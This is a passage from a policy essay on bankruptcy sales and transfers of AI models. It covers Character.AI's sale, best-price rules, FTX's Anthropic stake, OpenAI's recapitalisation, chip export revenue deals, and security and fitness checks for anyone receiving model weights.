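Price is a poorer guide for judging the licence. Disney's opening bid of $20 million was also its winning bid. Because the licence is non-exclusive, a second licensee's fee would add to Disney's, so the judge could usefully ask how hard the company looked for other licensees. The far larger licence fee Google paid in 2024 is weak evidence of what Disney should have paid, because Google also got the founders.

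A court that looked only at the bids would miss Disney's hiring. Disney expects to spend about nine times as much on the employees as it will pay for the technology. Realtid reports that the states argue this recruitment made it harder for others to bid. Archer (2026), in *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*, reports their claim that Disney had "locked down" the deal before the bankruptcy started.

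The $180 million pays for future work, and employees are free to leave a failing company, so it should not be counted as money taken from creditors. But technology is worth more to a company that employs the people who built it, so the hiring may have left Disney as the only serious bidder for the licence. The judge could ask whether anyone else had shown interest before September, and whether the former employees would have been free to help a different licensee.

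### The interests of everyone affected

Creditors are usually paid first, but here they may include people whom the product harmed. By October the company had reached preliminary settlements with five families who alleged that its chatbots had harmed their children. If the company still owes these families money, a higher price helps them, even if the buyer pays more because it faces few restrictions on using other people's chats. The states also have more than one interest, since they were negotiating to settle their own claims while asking the court to protect users. Their objections may still be right, but the judge should know what they stand to receive, as he should for anyone who supports the deal.

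Disney and its new employees had also negotiated releases from legal liability. Realtid reports that the judge let the sale process go ahead without approving these releases, which he left for a possible separate decision. This was sensible, because a release can take away the claims of people who have no part in the sale, and a good price for the licence does not justify that.

Because of the ombudsman, the court is unlikely to overlook the users' chats, but it could more easily overlook the models that the company trained on them. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* summarises an earlier notice in which 40 attorneys general said that the company used chat content to train and improve its product. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it. The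 states have asked the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive chats, and cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy similar models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its Kurbo programme had to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13.

The company's concession on minors, as Engadget quotes it, mentions accounts and data but not models. The judge could investigate the omission, because the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the sources of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied. Jones wants the judge to pause the sale until someone has reviewed those records.

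Excluding a model would probably cost this buyer less than it would cost the buyer of a frontier model. If the model's licence permits, Smirks and Pangs could fine-tune a fresh copy of the same open model on data it may lawfully use. A frontier model trained on unlawful data could not be replaced this way, and destroying it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a court would be under much more pressure to allow the sale.

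The concession also depends on the company knowing who is a minor. It may not cover a child who registered as an adult, and it is unclear what will happen to chats that a user who is now 18 wrote at 16.

Future users may need protection too. Ryan reports in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* that New York's attorney general found 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing with accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. The company disputed the attorney general's description of its safety practices and pointed to its age checks, content filters and limits on open-ended chat for under-18s. Alaska's acting attorney general replied, in a statement carried by Alaska Native News, that the restrictions on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. To make the restrictions last, the judge would have to write them into the sale order or rely on the new state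 laws.

The *Soundair* questions also omit any comparison between the sale and closing the service, which the company said it would do if no buyer wanted to run it. Justice Morawetz's question in *Nortel*, whether there is a better viable alternative, calls for that comparison. Closure would bring creditors less money, and users would lose a service on which active users spend an average of two hours a day. But if the company deleted the chats when it closed, the people who wrote them might be safer.

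### Integrity of the process

Court review resolved the problem of the undisclosed buyer. Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*, reports that the judge said he would approve the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs, after a court filing identified its backer as an affiliate of Octave, a private equity firm. Investors often set up a new company for an acquisition, so the bidder's age proves little by itself. The secrecy about its owners was more serious, because a judge can hardly find that an unknown buyer acted in good faith, as *Abbotts Dairies* requires.

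KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026) reported on 30 November that, even after the disclosure, the states were still questioning the terms that allow undisclosed foreign investors. Before final approval, the judge could require a full list of owners and notice of any change. That would tell him who controls the buyer, but not whether a new company can run the service safely when most of the people who built it now work for Disney. A finding of good faith does not cover that question either.

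Another detail resembles the chief executive's undisclosed job offer in *Abbotts Dairies*. According to the Oregon Attorney General, Character.AI's top lawyer is the only employee whom Smirks and Pangs would have to hire, although the company told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. The states found the hiring requirement in the contract. There may be an innocent reason for it, since a buyer facing this many investigations would want someone who knows them. The judge should still ask what part the lawyer played in choosing the bidder and when the two sides first discussed the job.

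### Fairness in how the sale was run

The fairness complaint in *Soundair* was that bidders had received too little information. The states' complaint about Character.AI is that bidders received information that the court and the public did not. A judge who asked only whether the seller had treated the bidders alike might find nothing wrong. The missing information concerns safety failures and matters most to people who were never going to bid. If some of it is commercially sensitive, the company could give it to the judge and the ombudsman in confidence.

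The states and the ombudsman have also had little time. The ombudsman took up her role less than two weeks before the auction. The company announced the winning bids on a Wednesday and the hearing is the following Monday, which leaves two full working days to examine the final terms. At the rate of loss the company reported when it filed, a week's delay would cost about $2 million, or 8% of the cash price for the business, and perhaps less now that most of the staff have left. That cost has to be weighed against the risk that, once the new owner has the chats from roughly 19 million US accounts not registered to minors, the court cannot be sure of recovering every copy.

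## Best price and when the highest bid should lose

The auction of Character.AI's business more than doubled the cash on offer, which helps the company's creditors. Whether a higher price is also a better result depends on whose interests the sale is meant to serve and what the court counts as part of the price.

### Whose price it is

In an American bankruptcy, the best price is the one that brings the most value to the estate and so to its creditors. Lepene and Wang (2025), in *The Art of the Auction*, call maximizing this value one of bankruptcy's fundamental goals, and recommend auctions because open bidding can show what an asset is worth when its value is uncertain. When a solvent company sells, the price is for its shareholders, and when a charity sells, it is for the charity's purpose. No one in these cases collects the price on behalf of people the buyer may later harm.

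The headline price of a bid can also be misleading, because a buyer may offer cash, its own shares, part of its future revenue or a promise to take over debts. A secured creditor, whose loan is backed by the company's assets, may bid by cancelling part of what the company owes it. For example, a creditor owed $500 million, secured on a model worth $300 million, can bid $400 million and give up little more than the $300 million it could have hoped to recover. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Auction Theory* (2025) warns that such bids can drive away buyers who would have to pay cash.

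For reasons like these, American sellers choose the "highest or otherwise best" bid, usually after consulting the main lenders and a committee of creditors. A lower bid most often wins because it is more certain to close. If a $100 million bid has an 80% chance of closing, a $90 million bid that is sure to close is better unless the seller could still get more than $50 million if the larger deal collapsed.

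The bankruptcy of Family Christian, a retail chain, tested the phrase. The seller chose an insider's bid over a higher one, and the losing bidder complained that the auction was rigged. The court accepted that a seller should weigh "contingencies, conditions, timing, or other uncertainties" as well as the amount. But as Lepene and Wang recount, it initially refused to approve the sale, partly because the chief executive had talked privately with the insider during the auction. A seller may choose a lower bid only if it has reasons that a judge can check.

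All these reasons protect the creditors' money. A court that preferred a safer buyer for the sake of outsiders would be stretching "otherwise best" beyond these uses. It could partly justify that preference by treating an unfit buyer as less certain to complete the purchase, since a security agency might block the deal. That argument works only if some agency has the power to block the deal and seems likely to do so.

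The bidding rules also have to state any preference for safety from the start. Lepene and Wang think bidders take part because they trust the process and understand that the highest bid wins. If a court passed over the top bid for a reason nobody had announced, serious buyers might stay away from the next sale.

### What it costs to exclude bidders

A simple model gives a rough estimate of what the seller loses when a reviewing body excludes some bidders. Suppose *n* bidders each know what the asset is worth to them, and these values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (in billions of dollars, say). In an open auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, so the winner pays roughly the second-highest value. On average, the *n* values divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps. The second-highest value is two gaps below 1, so the expected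 price is 1 − 2/(*n* + 1), or (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

| Number of bidders | Expected value of the asset to the winner | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Cutting the number of bidders from five to three lowers the expected price by a quarter, from 0.67 to 0.50. Cutting it from ten to eight lowers the price by only about 5%. Few companies can afford a frontier model and the computers to run it, so the smaller auction is probably more realistic.

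Creditors bear all of that loss, but about half of it is a gain to the winning bidder, who pays less. The winner values the asset at 0.75 on average, down from 0.83 before the exclusion. A body that considered everyone's interests would therefore put the cost of exclusion at about half of what the seller reports.

The model assumes that the excluded bidders are a random selection. If they were the two who valued the asset least, the price would stay at 0.67, and if they were the two who valued it most, it would fall to 0.33. Unfit bidders may well be among the keenest, because a buyer that does not intend to pay for proper security or safeguards has lower costs and can offer more. If so, excluding them would cost the seller more than the average suggests, but the buyer could have offered part of that money only because other people would carry the risk.

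Real bidders' values are also not independent. Everyone bidding for a frontier model is guessing at the same future market, so the winner is likely to be the one who guessed too high, and careful bidders lower their offers to allow for this. The formula is a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect. Lepene and Wang similarly find from practice that fewer bidders often lead to lower recoveries, but they accept that a sensitive asset may call for a smaller group of buyers whom the seller has vetted.

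The seller can recover a little of the loss by setting a minimum price. With three bidders and a minimum of 0.5, expected revenue rises from 0.50 to about 0.53, but one time in eight the asset goes unsold because nobody bids the minimum. That risk may be too great for an insolvent developer that cannot pay its staff for another month.

### A worked example with harm to outsiders

In this invented example, an insolvent developer has three offers for a model. A serious misuse of the model would cost outsiders $20 billion. Offers A and B each come from a single buyer. Offer C is for three non-exclusive licences at $280 million each, and each licensee receives a copy of the weights.

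| Offer | Price | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Price minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 million | 2% | $400 million | $500 million |
| B | $700 million | 0.5% | $100 million | $600 million |
| C | $840 million | 0.5% for each licensee | $300 million | $540 million |

The creditors would choose A and rank B last. Once expected harm is subtracted, B is best and A is worst.

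That ranking depends heavily on the size of the harm. A is best if the harm is below $12 billion, C is best between $12 billion and $14 billion, and B is best above $14 billion. Nobody can estimate the cost of a future cyberattack or epidemic that precisely.

The probabilities are no more certain. With the harm at $20 billion, A would match B if its chance of causing the harm were 1.5% instead of 2%, and no inspection of a buyer's security could reliably distinguish those probabilities. The value of offer C also depends on how the licensees' risks combine. The table adds them up, which is right if each licensee could cause a separate disaster. If all three risks came from the same event, with total damage of $20 billion, the expected harm would be $100 million and C would be worth $740 million, more than either of the others.

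Even with better estimates, subtracting expected harm from price has a deeper problem. It counts the seller's gain as making up for harm that falls on outsiders. Suppose the harm is only $10 billion. A is then worth $700 million after expected harm and B $650 million, so the calculation favours A. But choosing A gives the creditors $200 million more and exposes outsiders to $150 million more in expected harm, and the outsiders receive none of the creditors' gain.

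Liability could correct this, because a buyer that expected to pay for the damage would lower its bid. But a company that can raise $900 million to buy a model is unlikely to have $20 billion to compensate victims, so it has little reason to worry about damages beyond the value of its assets. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer were willing to sell it.

This is a good reason to apply a safety threshold before comparing prices. If the reviewing body allowed no more than a 1% chance of the harm, A would fail and B would pass. But the body has to apply the limit to the whole transaction. If it tested each of C's licensees separately, they would all pass and C would beat B on price, even though C's combined risk is about 1.5%.

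A threshold also has drawbacks. It ignores differences among the offers that pass, so a buyer with a 0.9% risk would beat one with a 0.1% risk by bidding a dollar more. It relies on the same uncertain probabilities, although the body needs to know only whether each offer's risk is above or below the threshold. And creditors, some of whom may need the money badly, receive $200 million less. The argument for accepting that loss is that the estate has no good claim to the part of a bid that exists only because strangers bear the risk.

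A backup bidder makes the threshold easier to enforce. American courts increasingly expect the seller to name a runner-up that must keep its offer open until the sale closes. If new evidence showed the winner was unfit, the court could turn to the runner-up, so it would be under less pressure to approve a bad buyer. The runner-up would also have to pass the threshold.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

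Prices for AI companies can also change so quickly that the date of a sale matters more than the choice of buyer. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid $500 million for an 8% stake in Anthropic in 2021, according to the news site Unchained. In early 2024 its bankruptcy estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, and it sold the rest later that year.

DatacenterDynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* reports that around two dozen investors took part in the first sale. The largest, the Abu Dhabi government's ATIC Third International Investment Company, bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, or about $30 each. The trading firm Jane Street spent almost $100 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* adds that funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares for over $44 million, also about $30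 each. At that price, FTX's whole stake was worth around $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what it had paid.

Dividing the stake opened the sale to investors who could not have bought all of it, which should have increased competition. Even so, one buyer took more than half of the first tranche.

Anthropic's value has since risen many times over, so the estate would have received far more if it had waited, but this does not show that the sale was careless. FTX's creditors had already lost access to their money, and keeping the shares would have meant betting that money on a young company. A court would judge the decision on what the estate knew in 2024.

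Unlike most insolvent sellers, the estate could wait, because it held shares in a healthy company. A failing chatbot company loses staff and customers every week. The *Nortel* question of whether a sale is warranted at this time therefore deserves a fuller answer for shares than for an operating business. Selling in tranches is a sensible compromise, because the estate can raise cash at once and review the decision before it sells the rest.

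Safety was a smaller issue than in a sale of the model itself, because a minority shareholder does not receive the weights. But the largest buyer was a foreign government, so a reviewing body should still have asked whether the shares came with votes, a board seat or access to confidential information.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

Value was harder to judge in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because there was no auction. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a business worth many billions of dollars grew under it. In October 2025 it carried out a recapitalisation, which changed who owned what share of the company. According to *Musk vs. OpenAI Ends on a Technicality* (2026), the business became a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit kept 26% and Microsoft held 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because charitable assets were at stake.

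They had one outside offer to compare it with. Earlier in 2025, a group led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company, had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board had rejected the bid. A 26% stake is worth more than that if the company is worth more than about $375 billion. At $500 billion, the stake would be worth $130 billion, and at $300 billion, $78 billion.

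This comparison is incomplete. Musk's group was bidding for control, which usually makes shares worth more, so a reviewer would need to know how much control the nonprofit kept. The value of a stake can also rise or fall, unlike cash. The bidder was also a competitor, and selling to a competitor may raise money for the charity but reduce choice for AI users.

A charity's money is a means to its purpose, so its board could have good reasons to reject the highest bid. If a nonprofit exists to make AI safe and widely beneficial, selling its most important asset to a buyer with other aims could defeat that purpose at any price. But a rejected bid is still evidence of what the asset is worth. If the nonprofit turned down $97.4 billion and ended up with something worth less, the board should have to explain what it got in place of the difference.

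Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), he asked the judge to intervene before the two attorneys general had approved the restructuring, and she refused. In September 2025 the company disclosed a substantially different version of the plan, which became the October recapitalisation.

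The case went to trial and ended on 18 May 2026 without an answer about value. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day.

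Musk announced an appeal, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The appeal may be hard to win, because whether he sued in time was a question of fact, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

According to IBTimes Australia, the jurors found that any harm to Musk had arisen before cut-off dates in 2021 or 2022, depending on the claim. The time limit for suing had therefore started to run years before the recapitalisation. A donor who waits to see how a restructuring turns out may lose the right to challenge the steps that led to it. Before consenting to such a deal, attorneys general should get an independent valuation and publish as much of it as they can, because a later lawsuit may not test the deal's valuation.

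### Whether price belongs in a release approval

In a sale, price helps decide who gets the asset. A release approval has no bidders, but money could still influence it if the agency treated a model's expected revenue as a reason for approval or the government charged for permission.

The U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies, sometimes for billions of dollars, so it could be tempted to favour whatever use would sell for the most. Under *47 U.S.C. § 309*, it may not base a finding of public interest on expected auction revenue when it decides what a band of frequencies is for or sets the areas and bandwidths that licences cover. Expected revenue may be a reason for its rules on how winners pay, as long as it is not the only or main one.

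The FCC can consider revenue once it has decided how the spectrum will be used. Its statutory aims in designing an auction include recovering part of the spectrum's value for the public, bringing new services into use quickly and avoiding the concentration of licences in too few hands. It normally has to set a minimum price. Bidders must submit information about themselves before they can take part, and the winner receives a licence only after the FCC has found it qualified. The FCC does not auction licences for some radio services that protect life and property.

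A legal limit on considering revenue may apply to only part of a sale. In *Ranger Cellular and Miller Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Ginsburg (2003) considered a complaint from two companies that had applied in the late 1980s for rural mobile-phone licences, which the FCC awarded by lottery at the time. The FCC later switched to an auction and let newcomers bid, because otherwise only three bidders would have been eligible. The companies argued that its real aim was to raise more money. The appeals court held that the limit they relied on covered only the rules on payment, so it did not stop the FCC from considering revenue when it let newcomers bid.

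The analogy between spectrum and AI models fails in some important ways. The FCC holds an auction when applicants want licences that they cannot all have, but two developers can both release their models, so no auction is needed to choose between them. Spectrum is also a public resource, whereas a model belongs to its developer, which weakens the case for making the developer pay the public for it.

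The FCC's reason for trusting high bidders does not apply to frontier models either. It argued in the *Ranger* case that the highest bidder will be eager to put the licence to a use the public values, since only such a use would repay the investment. That is plausible for a phone network, which earns money by serving customers. But a criminal group or a hostile government might pay a great deal for a model because it could be used to harm the public.

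A reviewing body should first decide whether a release or transfer is acceptable, without considering what anyone would earn from it. If several qualified buyers then want something only one can have, price is a reasonable way to choose among them.

The body can still consider a model's benefits. Under spectrum law, the FCC may consider consumer demand even where it must ignore auction revenue. The body could similarly ask how much a model would help doctors or software engineers. The developer's income forecast is a poor measure of this benefit, because lucrative uses can have little public value and an openly released model can be very useful without earning anything.

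### Paying for permission to export chips

The United States has recently taken a share of revenue in return for permission to export AI chips. This is another analogy for releasing a model, not a direct example, but it shows what can happen when the body that assesses a risk also profits from accepting it.

In August 2025 the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain restricted chips to China. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports President Trump's account that he first asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% and wanted the country to be paid because "I'm giving you a release." Officials at the agency that issues the licences had no warning, and some of its lawyers learned of the deal from the press.

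A larger share followed when Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Huang described that negotiation to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%, which Huang accepted.

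These payments faced two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, a White House proclamation instead imposed a 25% duty on importing certain advanced chips, with exceptions such as chips for American data centres.

Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the duty in effect carries out Trump's promise of a 25% share. Most Nvidia chips come from abroad, but the new export rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China, so they have to enter the country, which triggers the duty. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests this may be a way to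 collect the money without breaking the ban on licence fees. Nvidia's first licence, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported in February, was subject to both the inspection and the duty.

Risk comes in degrees, and economists often recommend a charge on a harmful activity because it discourages the sales that are worth least to the seller. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, therefore oversimplified when he objected to the 2025 deal on the ground that if the sales endanger national security, the government should prohibit them and not make money from them. But a charge should reflect the size of the harm, and neither account of the bargaining, from 20% to 15% in one case and from 50% to 25% in the other, includes an estimate of the damage the chips might do.

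Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, made a more persuasive criticism to Export Compliance Daily. He warned of "perverse budgetary incentives", meaning that agencies may grant licences that weaken national security because they want the money. The amounts are large enough to make this a concern. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. A 25% charge on all of these sales would be $600 million, although the duty depends on import values and may not cover every product. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

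An outsider cannot tell whether officials would have approved the same chip sales if the government had received nothing. The January rule contains genuine security conditions, including checks on customers, limits on who may use the chips remotely, and a cap on exports to China relative to American sales. But files that a House committee released in November show approval for nearly 580,000 H200 chips, some of them for companies that the committee said the US government had designated as Chinese military companies.

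Gifts raise the same doubt. IBTimes UK's *Trump's China Chip Deal With NVIDIA Faces Scrutiny Over $25 Million Donation* reports Huang's testimony that the White House asked Nvidia to contribute to the president's new ballroom. Nvidia pledged the money in October 2025, about two months before Trump announced the H200 decision. No public evidence shows that Nvidia gave it in exchange for the decision, but the agency that has to defend the licences must now address that suspicion too.

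A government that took a share of a model's revenue would have a similar conflict of interest, which would continue after it approved the model. If testers later found a dangerous capability, withdrawing the model would reduce the government's income. Owning shares in a developer would create the same conflict. Trump has said he has considered a government stake in Nvidia, but a stake in a company whose models the government also tests would be harder to justify.

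Testing costs money, and it may be fair for developers to pay for it. Spectrum law lets the FCC keep enough auction proceeds to cover the cost of running the auctions, and nearly all the rest goes to the Treasury or to funds Congress has named. For model releases, Congress could set a flat testing fee that a developer pays in advance and does not get back if the agency refuses approval, so that the agency would earn the same amount whichever way it decided.

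## Whether the recipient is fit to hold the model

Neither the *Soundair* test nor section 363 covers what a buyer is able and likely to do with the asset. A body reviewing the transfer of a frontier model needs to know this before it compares prices, and how closely it should look depends on what the recipient will get. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues distinguish companies that fine-tune a licensed model and hold the resulting weights from companies that only have a contract to use a model on its owner's computers. A buyer that takes over an access contract has no weights to guard, but one that receives the weights should go through all the checks below.

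### What stays behind when the weights move

Many of the protections around a hosted model belong to the developer's service, and a copy of the weights comes without them.

| Protection | Where it is | What happens when someone else gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that the developer trained into the model | In the weights | They move with the copy, but the new holder can train them away |
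| Filters on requests and answers | In the developer's software | The recipient has to build, buy or license its own |
| Checks on users and the power to close accounts | In the developer's service | The recipient decides who may use the model |
| Monitoring and incident response | With the developer's staff | The developer can no longer see how people use the copy |
| Terms of use | In the developer's contracts | They bind the recipient only if its own contract or a court order includes them |

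In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND examined what else someone holding a model's weights would need to misuse it. They would need the architecture (the layout of the network), which they might work out from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of output.

A seller can include its filters in the deal, as Character.AI proposes to do with the safety systems in Disney's licence. But users keep finding ways around filters, so the recipient also needs people who can update them.

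### Ownership and foreign control

The reviewing body should begin with whoever can give the recipient instructions. The name on the contract may not show who that is, as the court found when Character.AI's bidder did not at first disclose its backer. Ownership percentages can mislead too. If a state fund owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of another, which owns 51% of the buyer, the fund's financial share of the buyer is only 13%, but it can win an ordinary shareholder vote at every step. A lender may have similar influence without owning any shares. RAND lists vetting investors among its measures for protecting weights from state hackers.

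American rules on exporting AI chips offer a useful analogy for model transfers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires exporters to find out whether a foreign data centre's customers are owned or controlled, even indirectly, from China or certain other countries. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Commerce Department has legal authority for the whole rule. A similar presumption would still suit model transfers when a recipient does not provide enough information about its ownership, because the recipient knows who its backers are and the reviewing body does not.

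Foreign control of the recipient warrants closer scrutiny, but it is a crude measure of risk. A well-run company in an allied country may guard a model better than a careless domestic one. The reviewing body should ask whether a foreign government could force the recipient to hand over the weights, and what that government would probably do with them.

### Security against theft

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

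| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
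| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are so large. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to transfer out, which gives staff time to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits very useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would disrupt legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about the top security levels in general. Some believed that SL3 measures could stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations.

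RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that is roughly right, a reviewing body that demanded SL4 from every buyer would be asking for better security than most sellers have.

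For a sale, the seller's own security level is a sensible minimum for the buyer. If the buyer meets it and the seller deletes its copies, the weights should be no easier to steal than before. A more dangerous model may need a higher level, and a sale could improve security if the buyer meets that level and the seller doesn't. Baker Donelson notes that companies in financial trouble have often cut security spending and staff, so a court that delays a sale to investigate the buyer should ask who is guarding the weights in the meantime. Creditors also have a financial interest in keeping the weights secure, because weights usually have legal protection only as trade secrets, and an owner that fails to take reasonable steps to keep them secret may lose that protection.

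Licensing a model increases the risk of losing its weights, even if every licensee is as secure as the owner. Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a year. With an owner and ten licensees, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is about 20%. RAND also warns that one poorly guarded copy can defeat the protection of all the others. The body should judge a recipient by its least secure copy, including backups.

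Leaks can start with a recipient. RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, both after the developer had given copies to selected outsiders. A recipient's contractors can also be a security risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The account does not say the group stole the weights.

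### Safeguards, intended use and resale

A recipient that plans to offer the model to the public should have its safeguards working before it receives the weights. The reviewing body could require a trial in which the seller hosts the model and the recipient runs its own filters and account checks. Testers would send dangerous requests, then record how many got through and how long the recipient's staff took to respond. A hospital that will run the model only for its own doctors can use simpler filters but needs the same protection against theft.

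Intentions are harder to test, because anyone can write a respectable business plan. The body can compare the plan with evidence that is hard to fake, such as the computing power the recipient has ordered, the people it has hired and the customers it has signed. It should be suspicious of a company that says it wants to build a customer-service assistant but insists on a version without cyber safeguards.

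A recipient's plans can change after the deal closes, so a sale order or licence could require fresh consent before the recipient puts a model to a materially different use. WilmerHale explains that the chip rule similarly treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the chips don't move.

These checks are wasted if the recipient can pass the model to someone who has not been checked. A non-exclusive licensee usually needs the owner's consent to transfer its licence, but a buyer that owns the weights can normally resell them. The sale terms should therefore require the next buyer to pass the same review and treat a takeover of the recipient as a resale.

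American bankruptcy law, like section 36 in Canada, can leave weights with licensees that the new owner did not choose. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee of intellectual property keep its rights after a bankrupt owner rejects the licence agreement, as long as the licensee continues paying royalties. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights protected as trade secrets would probably qualify, and says these rights generally survive a sale of the business.

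The firm also recommends escrow, in which an independent agent keeps a copy of the weights and releases it to the customer if the supplier becomes insolvent. This protects customers that depend on the model, but it creates another copy to guard, and the customer may receive the weights just when the developer can no longer supervise their use. Both the agent and the customer should pass the fitness checks before the escrow begins.

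### Legal tools after closing

Foreign-investment review lets a government block or reverse a purchase by a foreign buyer. In the United States, an interagency committee, CFIUS, examines such deals, and the president can order a buyer to sell. The government can still threaten penalties or a forced sale after a deal closes, but neither would erase what people have already learned. The review also does not cover unfit domestic buyers, and it may not cover a simple licence, since the licensee acquires no stake in a business.

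American export controls briefly included a test of who was fit to hold model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first American controls on the weights of advanced closed models. They applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the weights could not go to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in a favoured group of countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. Models whose weights were already public were exempt.

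The government never put this test into practice. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 controls therefore remained law, although nobody was enforcing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November chip rule removed the export category for model weights.

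The department can still try to restrict a particular company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's claim of authority over models novel. Even a clear law would be hard to enforce after a transfer, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but may be unable to tell whether someone has copied a file.

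A bankruptcy judge can write conditions into the order approving a sale and penalise a buyer that breaks them. The order clears many old claims, but Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out that it may not shield the buyer from liability for how it later uses the model. According to Baker Donelson, the court in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe held that state privacy laws still constrained the sale. Those laws already existed, but few laws say how a buyer must guard a frontier model, so the judge would have to spell out the requirements in the order.

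Someone also has to check that the buyer obeys the court's order. Once the creditors have their money, they have little reason to monitor the buyer, and the court has no inspectors. The order should name an independent auditor, make the buyer pay for the audits, and give a public body the right to bring breaches back to court.

An undertaking is a promise that the recipient makes to the seller or an authority. A promise to an insolvent seller may become useless when the seller closes, so it is better to make it to an attorney general or agency that will still exist. If the recipient breaks the promise, damages may come too late or exceed what it can pay. The seller could instead leave part of the price with an escrow agent until the buyer passes a security audit, but this would work only for requirements that the buyer can meet fairly soon.

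Keeping the model on the seller's servers is the easiest arrangement to enforce, because the seller can cut off access without going to court. If the seller is insolvent, an independent host could take over. Users can still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, which RAND counts among the ways to steal a model's capabilities. An honest customer may worry about losing access without good reason, so the contract should specify when the host may suspend the service and how the customer can object.

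### The reviews of Manus and TikTok

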